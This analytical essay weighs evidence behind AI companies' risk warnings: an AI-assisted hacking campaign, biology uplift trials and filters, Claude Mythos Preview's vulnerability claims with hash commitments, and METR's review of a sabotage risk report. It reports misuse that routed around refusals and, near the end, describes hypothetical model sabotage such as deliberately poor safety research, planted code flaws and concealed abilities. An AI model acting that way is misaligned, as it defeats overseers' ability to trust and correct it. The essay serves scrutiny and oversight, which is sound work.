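Much of the report's apparently wide support came from people repeating Anthropic. At the congressional hearing in December 2025, Graham described the attack again, and another witness, the security investor Michael Coates, cited Anthropic's announcement. MITRE ATT&CK, a reference database of hacking techniques and campaigns, lists the operation with the same details and attributes it to an actor with a "likely" link to China. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which held the hearing, was a little more cautious than Anthropic and called the operation "partially autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

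Errors spread in the same way. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had claimed only a handful of successes. After the hearing, Lee called the attack "confirmed" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organization SANS. Lee also described the targets as American, although Graham's written testimony referred to foreign governments and global companies. The article repeated the figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected a month earlier. These writers had no second source to check the numbers against.

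Anthropic's report should have been easier to confirm than OpenAI's warning. Anyone could test GPT-2 once it was public, but nobody could easily tell whether it had caused harm or whether the delay had prevented any. Anthropic described a past event, and other people had evidence of it. A victim or a government agency could have publicly confirmed the main facts without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and so could an outside security firm if Anthropic had let it read the logs.

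Anthropic's next major case was easier to check. In September 2026 it reported that hackers linked to Russia had used Claude against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations. This time Anthropic (2026) said its attribution agreed with public reporting by others. It also published indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The new case adds credibility to the general warning of 2025 that state hackers would use such models, but it does not confirm the Chinese campaign. Martin also notes that Anthropic did not say how much misuse it detects overall, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the cases it publishes are typical.

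## AI and biological weapons: evidence too dangerous to publish

Anthropic could publish traces of the Russia-linked hacking campaign after disrupting it, but knowledge of how to make a biological weapon stays dangerous. When an AI company warns about such weapons, some of the evidence may therefore never become public.

### How companies test for the danger

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how risky it is. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers sets of specialist questions, uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

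| Test | What the testers do | What companies usually publish | What they usually hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert question set | Ask the model hard questions that specialists wrote | The score, and often how specialists did | Many of the questions and answers |
| Uplift trial | Give some people a model and the internet, and others only the internet | The number of people and each group's results | The transcripts and the detailed marking scheme |
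| Expert red-teaming | Try to get dangerous help, then judge how useful it was | An overall verdict | The conversations, and the points where the model failed |

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But a score does not show where the model went wrong, and a model that gives nine good answers and one ruinous one may be no help to a beginner. Companies have good reason to keep these errors secret, because an attacker could use a list of them to learn which answers to distrust.

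Some information is kept secret to protect the test itself. In an uplift study described below, a few participants found questions from two public sets posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early.

Companies also withhold information to protect themselves. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the internal version has more detail on company secrets, unfinished analyses, and information that could help attackers. Only the last of these is an information hazard. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of company reports, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards, while Google DeepMind had published almost nothing and xAI had mentioned "filters" without explaining them. If two companies can safely publish an outline, the risk of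 helping attackers is a weak reason for the others not to.

### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, including filters that block help with weapons and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* said that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards unless the company has established that a model is far enough below a danger threshold.

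OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it chose to treat its new agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this, and the *GPT-5* system card repeated the statement soon afterward.

The published scores were inconclusive. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent got four out of ten questions right on one set, compared with 1.5 for o3. With only ten questions, each answer changes the score by ten percentage points. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside summary, judged that the agent performed much like o3 overall on OpenAI's danger tests.

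Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous, but the cost-loss rule did not require them to. The filters use some extra computing power and sometimes block a legitimate question, while an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, so even a probability far below 1% could justify the filters. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence.

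"We can't rule it out" is a weak warning because it depends on the tests as well as the model. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, so it could truthfully say this about a harmless model. The phrase also gives listeners no probability that could be revised down, as was true when the probability of a pandemic was "unknown" in 1976.

Anthropic has since made stronger claims. It now uses two thresholds, a lower one for helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and a higher one for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not meet the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* said its tests showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. The September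 system card for Mythos 5.1 said the model met the lower threshold but not the higher one, a judgment Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". OpenAI's wording changed less. Its *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026) said the company was "treating" two new models as High in biology.

The two thresholds are easy to confuse. Anthropic adopted its May 2025 safeguards because of what novices might do. In September 2026 it wrote that tests "clearly showed" Claude Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Because that statement was about experts, it doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, but a critic could quote it as an admission that they were.

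### What the trials found

AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They gave them difficult problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

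The sample was small, and just ten people answered most of the written questions. Nobody had to make anything work in a laboratory either.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of laboratory work run by the research group Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them AI models, with safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

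Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using OpenAI's o1 with people using only the internet, but was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

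### How a high score and a null result can both be true

Question sets and laboratory trials measure different things. Specialists write the questions, so the model gets a clear problem in the right technical terms. In a laboratory trial, a beginner has to work out what to ask the model, recognize wrong answers, and carry out the procedure by hand.

Suppose 80% of beginners can produce a sound plan with a model and 20% can without one, but only 7% of people with a sound plan can carry it out. About 5.6% of beginners with a model would then succeed, compared with 1.4% of those without. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that is roughly four successes against one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial would probably show no significant difference even though the model had quadrupled the success rate.

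Fewer people completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial than expected. Its planners had predicted that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed, and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. A fivefold increase is unlikely, which is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made beginners competent in the laboratory by mid-2025.

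The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed one task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

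That 41% is probably too high for beginners in general, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, their colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), warn against relying on inexperience to stop attackers. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of the same size with 2026 models, so the null result and the strongest warnings concern different generations of AI.

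### Could any result count against the warning?

Critics can fairly complain that the warning seems to survive every result. A high model score is treated as a sign of danger, but when a trial finds no effect, defenders of the warning can reply that the trial was too small, the models have improved since, or the researchers tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the last of these arguments, because it holds that help for experts matters more than help for novices. Each reply may be correct, but the warning is hard to disprove if there is always another reply.

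The company also chooses the threshold, designs many of the tests, and decides whether the model has passed. Anthropic has pointed out that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentions biological risk. That makes it less likely that one company invented the concern to get attention, but companies that read the same research can repeat its mistakes.

There are good replies to part of this objection. Anthropic's tests have sometimes cleared a model. The company decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4, did not need the stricter safeguards, and it still says that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold. People were also worried about experts before the novice trial's disappointing results. Anthropic's May 2025 card, published nine months before those results, already included expert red-teaming for a more serious level of danger.

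Some outsiders worry that the tests are too lenient. *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably does not reach the higher threshold. But it objected that the verdict depended on the subjective judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. It estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. It also criticized Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the private evidence on this risk, although outsiders had reviewed the model for other dangers.

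Withholding the evidence leads some readers to suspect exaggeration and others to suspect complacency. The tests can come out either way, so their results could count against the warning. The charge that no evidence could do so is closer to true of the public announcements. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it did not say what test result would lead to that conclusion.

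### Showing more without publishing a recipe

The Active Site trial shows how much researchers can publish safely. The researchers used proxy tasks that call for similar skills but produce nothing dangerous. They registered the main outcome publicly before participants started, and the analysis plan before learning who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using numbers from a public random-number service, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged the assignment. Biosecurity, virology and national security experts on an advisory board then approved publication. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the trial, so the board was not fully independent of AI companies.

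A proxy can mislead in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

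The same essay recommends running a new trial about every six months and deciding which results should trigger action. A company could also say which result would make it less worried. For example, it could commit to narrowing its filters if a trial of its current model rules out a doubling of novices' success rate. That would take more than four times as many people as Active Site's trial had. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, based on the method Active Site used to choose its sample size.

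Forecasters have already tied a result that anyone can check to a stated change in risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That number is a guess. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results of a completed trial and each other's forecasts. People who disagree widely can evidently learn something from a published trial, even when they cannot see the most dangerous evidence.

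### Counting blocked misuse

Companies also report how often people try to misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Much biological research could lead to either a treatment or a weapon, so even someone who read every message might not know which the researcher wanted.

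Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It said most were ordinary civilian science, though a headline could misreport them as 35 weapons projects. Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that researchers linked to these states evade its controls, and said they did not show that an attack was imminent.

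Even a clear case is hard to count. One of the five accounts was a reseller serving more than a dozen customers, so banning it might count as one case or many. In another case, the people running a banned service were back within days, and they had set it up to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Blocking a request therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the attempt. A count of blocked requests would also have missed most of the work in three of the five cases. The filters let that work through, partly because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

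A rising count would be no easier to interpret. It could mean that more people were trying to make weapons, that the company had more users, or that it had widened its filters and was catching more harmless questions.

Careful checking can greatly reduce an alarming number. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic used another model to search the unfiltered conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorized red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

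If Anthropic had published only the figure of 1,197, readers would have had good reason to be frightened. The final count of zero is not very reassuring either, since contractors doing paid work are unlike the general public, and the model that searched the conversations may have missed something. But readers can at least see how Anthropic got from 1,197 to zero. Companies could publish the same breakdown for blocked requests from the public without helping anyone make a weapon. They could report how many requests they checked, how many the filters stopped, how many of those came from testers, and how many still looked dangerous after a person had read them.

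## Claude Mythos Preview: a warning with its proof promised for later

Evidence about software flaws, unlike evidence about biological weapons, can eventually become public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The company withheld the model from the public and promised to prove some of its claims within months.

Anthropic (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and browser. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar one.

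Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that they could describe only a few of the flaws because over 99% were still unpatched. One they described was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also tested how often the model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Firefox's developers had already patched these flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so the result does not measure the danger to an ordinary user.

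Withholding Mythos Preview was a costlier signal than OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2, because Anthropic could have sold access to it. But Anthropic also got a lot of publicity, and by June it was selling Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class but blocks work useful for hacking. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move".

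### Committing to a secret document

Anthropic handled the unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure. The usual rule, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the repair. Carlini and colleagues admitted that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify", so they published cryptographic commitments to some of the hidden evidence. The method has four steps:

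1. Write a document that describes the flaw, or a program that demonstrates it.
2. Run the file through SHA-3, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash, and publish the hash.
3. Publish the file itself once it is safe to do so.
4. Anyone can then run the file through SHA-3 and check that the result matches the hash from step 2.

This works because changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-3 hash, or to make two files with the same hash. For the version of SHA-3 Anthropic used in April, finding two such files by trial and error would take about 2¹¹² attempts, a number with 34 digits.

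However, an attacker can uncover a short or predictable document by guessing. If a researcher commits to the sentence "The flaw is in Firefox.", an attacker can write the same sentence about Chrome, Safari and Firefox, hash all three, and see which one matches. With 1,000 programs and 50 types of flaw, there are still only 50,000 sentences to try, which would take a laptop about a second. The researcher can prevent this by adding random text, such as 32 characters from 0–9 and a–f, and revealing it later with the sentence. The attacker would then have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ versions of each sentence. A detailed technical report is hard to guess even without random text, because the attacker would have to reproduce every word.

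If the hash later matches, the warner must have had the file when the hash was posted and cannot have altered it since. But a hash on the warner's own website proves the date only if somebody else kept a copy of the page. The hash also doesn't show that the flaw is serious, that the description is true, or that an AI model found the flaw. Carlini and colleagues noted in a footnote that a commitment doesn't show what is in the files and that "they could be empty".

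A dishonest warner could also publish hashes of many documents and reveal only the convenient ones. For example, they could fake a perfect record on ten yes-or-no predictions by publishing hashes of all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later revealing the set that turned out right. Readers therefore need to count the hashes whose documents are never revealed.

### Were the documents revealed?

On April 7, Anthropic published 15 hashes, each of a document it was withholding. The documents covered attacks on web browsers, ways to take control of a computer, a way past a phone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptography software, among other things. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever had to fix it. For flaws it had already reported by April 7, that meant August 20 at the latest. For the others, the 135 days would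 start only when Anthropic chose to report them.

It is not clear whether Anthropic kept this promise. On July 17, when it still had time, the page listed all 15 hashes without links. Anthropic's next major update on the project, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), came out on August 21, a day after the deadline for the earliest flaws, and did not mention them. Without the documents, the hashes show only that Anthropic had 15 files.

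Anthropic has since revealed many other flaws through a much larger public ledger, launched on May 22. Readers cannot use the ledger to determine what happened to the April documents, because it uses a different version of SHA-3 that produces longer hashes. One entry, for example, describes a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. It resembles a flaw that Carlini and colleagues described in April without naming the program, but only the original file could confirm that they are the same.

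Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry on the ledger. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes a file with the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and other details. Anyone can then compare the file's hash with the one listed earlier. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even when it withdraws a finding, so readers can count the hashes whose files it has not published. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic (2026) notes that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash.

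Outside copies help with this problem. On May 23, Coopersmith (2026) posted *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* to a public security mailing list, quoting the previous day's figures of 1,596 flaws reported in 281 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). Because that copy exists, Anthropic could not quietly change those numbers now.

The most thorough outside check came from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being disclosed and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allowed extensions, so the delays did not necessarily break the rules, but they made the deadline less useful as a test.

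After Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that its totals did not agree. The summary gave 421 repaired flaws, but the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Some of the gap may have been repaired flaws whose details were still secret. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals and said many of its reported findings were duplicates. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone could repeat Garrity's count.

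The repairs are better evidence than the hashes because they show that the people responsible for the software agreed there was something to fix, while a matching hash shows only that Anthropic wrote something down. The ledger links to public security notices for flaws in the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL, and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

Anthropic will also reveal flaws sooner. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for the two most serious levels and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws reported from January 1, 2027. Long secrecy protects users less when several people with AI tools may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws on the ledger that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Doubters will also get the evidence sooner, although Anthropic reserves the right to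 adjust the limits.

Secrecy can also stop defenders from helping each other. Representative Josh Gottheimer, in a letter quoted by Tech Brew, objected to contracts that would prevent organizations from warning others about urgent risks. A hash does not help, because a hospital cannot repair a flaw when all it has is a 56-character string.

### A sample of the unseen thousands

Anthropic could not show readers the thousands of unrepaired flaws, so it reported results from a sample. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and rated each flaw as low, medium, high or critical. Their rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

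If the contractors had reviewed a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198), or about 4.4 percentage points. The rate for all the reports would then probably be between 85% and 93%.

But Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe, so the sample was not random. Suppose the contractors would agree with 89% of the ratings for flaws like these but only 50% of the ratings for the rest, which make up four-fifths of the total. The overall rate would then be about 58%. Reviewing another 2,000 of the most severe-looking flaws would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the bias in the estimate.

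A larger review in May was less favorable, finding that the model had rated many flaws as more serious than they were. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had by then assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic used the lower rate to cut its estimate of such flaws in open-source software from 6,202 to nearly 3,900, which still supports the claim of "thousands".

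By November 2, the ledger had 1,868 flaws that both the model and an outside firm had rated:

| Model's rating | Flaws | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

The overall rate of exact agreement was 88%, almost the same as in April. But the firms upheld only just over half of the critical ratings, which matter most to a warning, and rated most of the others high.

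This table also makes the model look better than the May review did. The firms agreed that 96% of the flaws the model rated high or critical belonged in one of those two levels, compared with 62% in May. The model may have improved, but selection probably explains much of the difference. The ledger lists flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones, so false alarms and flaws the firms downgraded are less likely to be on it.

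The software's maintainers judged the model's severity ratings more harshly. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers by late August, the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic says maintainers often apply rules of their own that the model does not have. That is a reasonable explanation, but maintainers also usually know better than outsiders whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

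### Skeptics and outside tests

Some critics accused Anthropic of crying wolf. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the model's 244-page system card omitted the number of flaws the model had found. The complaint was fair, but the omission was not evidence that the flaws were imaginary. Anthropic has since published much of what the critic said was missing, including the share of findings that proved real.

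Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's "trust us" was a big problem. Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the data Anthropic was withholding. The reader was right, because neither critics nor supporters of a claim can prove their case while the evidence is secret.

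Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, had better evidence. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and experts have checked its code unusually often. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it, and Stenberg's team confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model did noticeably better than earlier tools. But curl's developers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws, so there may have been few left to find.

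The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

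In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The new version also finished a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results are good evidence that the model could attack weak systems without help, because AISI set the tasks and Anthropic did not grade them. But the simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It also did not check Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws.

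The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and considered finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, which means building a working attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

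The trend would have predicted a model this good at exploitation in about November 2026, but Anthropic had one in April. Epoch AI also found that some people had seen little difference between the two companies' models because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic supplied some of the index's scores, so the index is not completely independent of the company, but AISI's results support the same conclusion.

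Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, partly because there was no suitable test. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false reports and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Schneier's flat denial therefore overstated the evidence, as did news stories that treated finding and exploiting flaws as a single leap.

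### Repairs as a trace of prevention

Project Glasswing left the kind of record that most organizations failed to keep when they repaired the Y2K problem. For open-source software, Anthropic has published running totals:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
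| Known repairs | 75, counting only high and critical flaws | 629, counting all flaws |

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Between May and November, Anthropic's backlog of unreported possible flaws grew from roughly 21,400 to 32,900, though many of these may be duplicates or too minor to report. Of the 5,087 it did report, it sent 3,225 to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

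The partner organizations found many more flaws in their own software, including over 10,000 high or critical ones by late May. Outsiders cannot check most of these on the ledger, but some of the effects are public. After using Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high and critical flaws that notable organizations published in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

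Some of this is due to far more people searching for flaws, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models and OpenAI started a similar program. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. For example, in the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money.

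The money matters less in judging whether the warning did any good, because Anthropic's announcement brought in both the model and the money, and the flaws are gone whichever one led to the fixes. How much harm this prevented depends on whether attackers would have found and used the same flaws.

Attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI has helped people find. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the rate for all flaws is about the same. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing had by then led to 126 entries in the standard public list of flaws, only one of which had a confirmed attack.

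Skeptics can take the low rate as a sign that the flaws were unimportant, and Anthropic's supporters can credit it to timely repairs. As a rough estimate, if attackers would otherwise have used 1.3% of the 629 repaired open-source flaws, the repairs stopped them from using about eight. The true figure could be much higher, because the 1.3% comes from a period when few attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. Even eight could be a lot, since one flaw in a program that millions of people use can lead to thousands of break-ins.

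### The attacks of fall 2026

Some people quickly decided that the warning was exaggerated. On May 20, GigaLaw's *Hacking Fears Created by Anthropic's Mythos Appear Overstated* summarized a report that the early fears were "looking overstated a month after its release". A quiet month was weak evidence, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected defenders, and its warning was mainly about what would happen once other people had similar models.

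Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, later gave a timeframe for part of that warning. It said that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of this class and might release them without adequate safeguards, and that cyberattacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. People will be able to judge the first part by June 2027, although they may disagree about what counts as "many". The prediction about attacks is harder to test, because it depends on what the other companies do.

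Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods in the first half of 2026. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

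The rise supports the general warning that AI would make hacking more common. It is weaker support for Anthropic's claim that a model like Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws nobody knew about. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Good practice includes installing fixes promptly, but an unknown flaw has no fix, so the attackers probably relied mostly on known flaws and other familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords.

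Project Glasswing may have kept the fall from being worse, but counting attacks cannot show whether it did. A better test would record, for each serious break-in, whether the attacker used a flaw that was unknown at the time and whether AI helped find it. If the share of break-ins using unknown flaws found with AI's help rises as more companies release models like Mythos Preview, that will be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's warning than a rise in the total number of break-ins.

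## METR's reviews: outsiders who read what the public cannot

A published hash cannot show whether a secret document supports a company's claims, so someone outside the company has to read it. Since 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has read unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports and published its opinion of them. These reports mostly argue that a model is safe enough to use, but outsiders who cannot see the evidence find a reassurance as hard to check as a warning.

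### What METR saw in the first review

The first report METR reviewed was about sabotage, which Anthropic defines as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, or hide a flaw in code for a later model to use. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of checking. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, sample test data, and answers to questions in writing and on calls. METR sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To test the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview,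 which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

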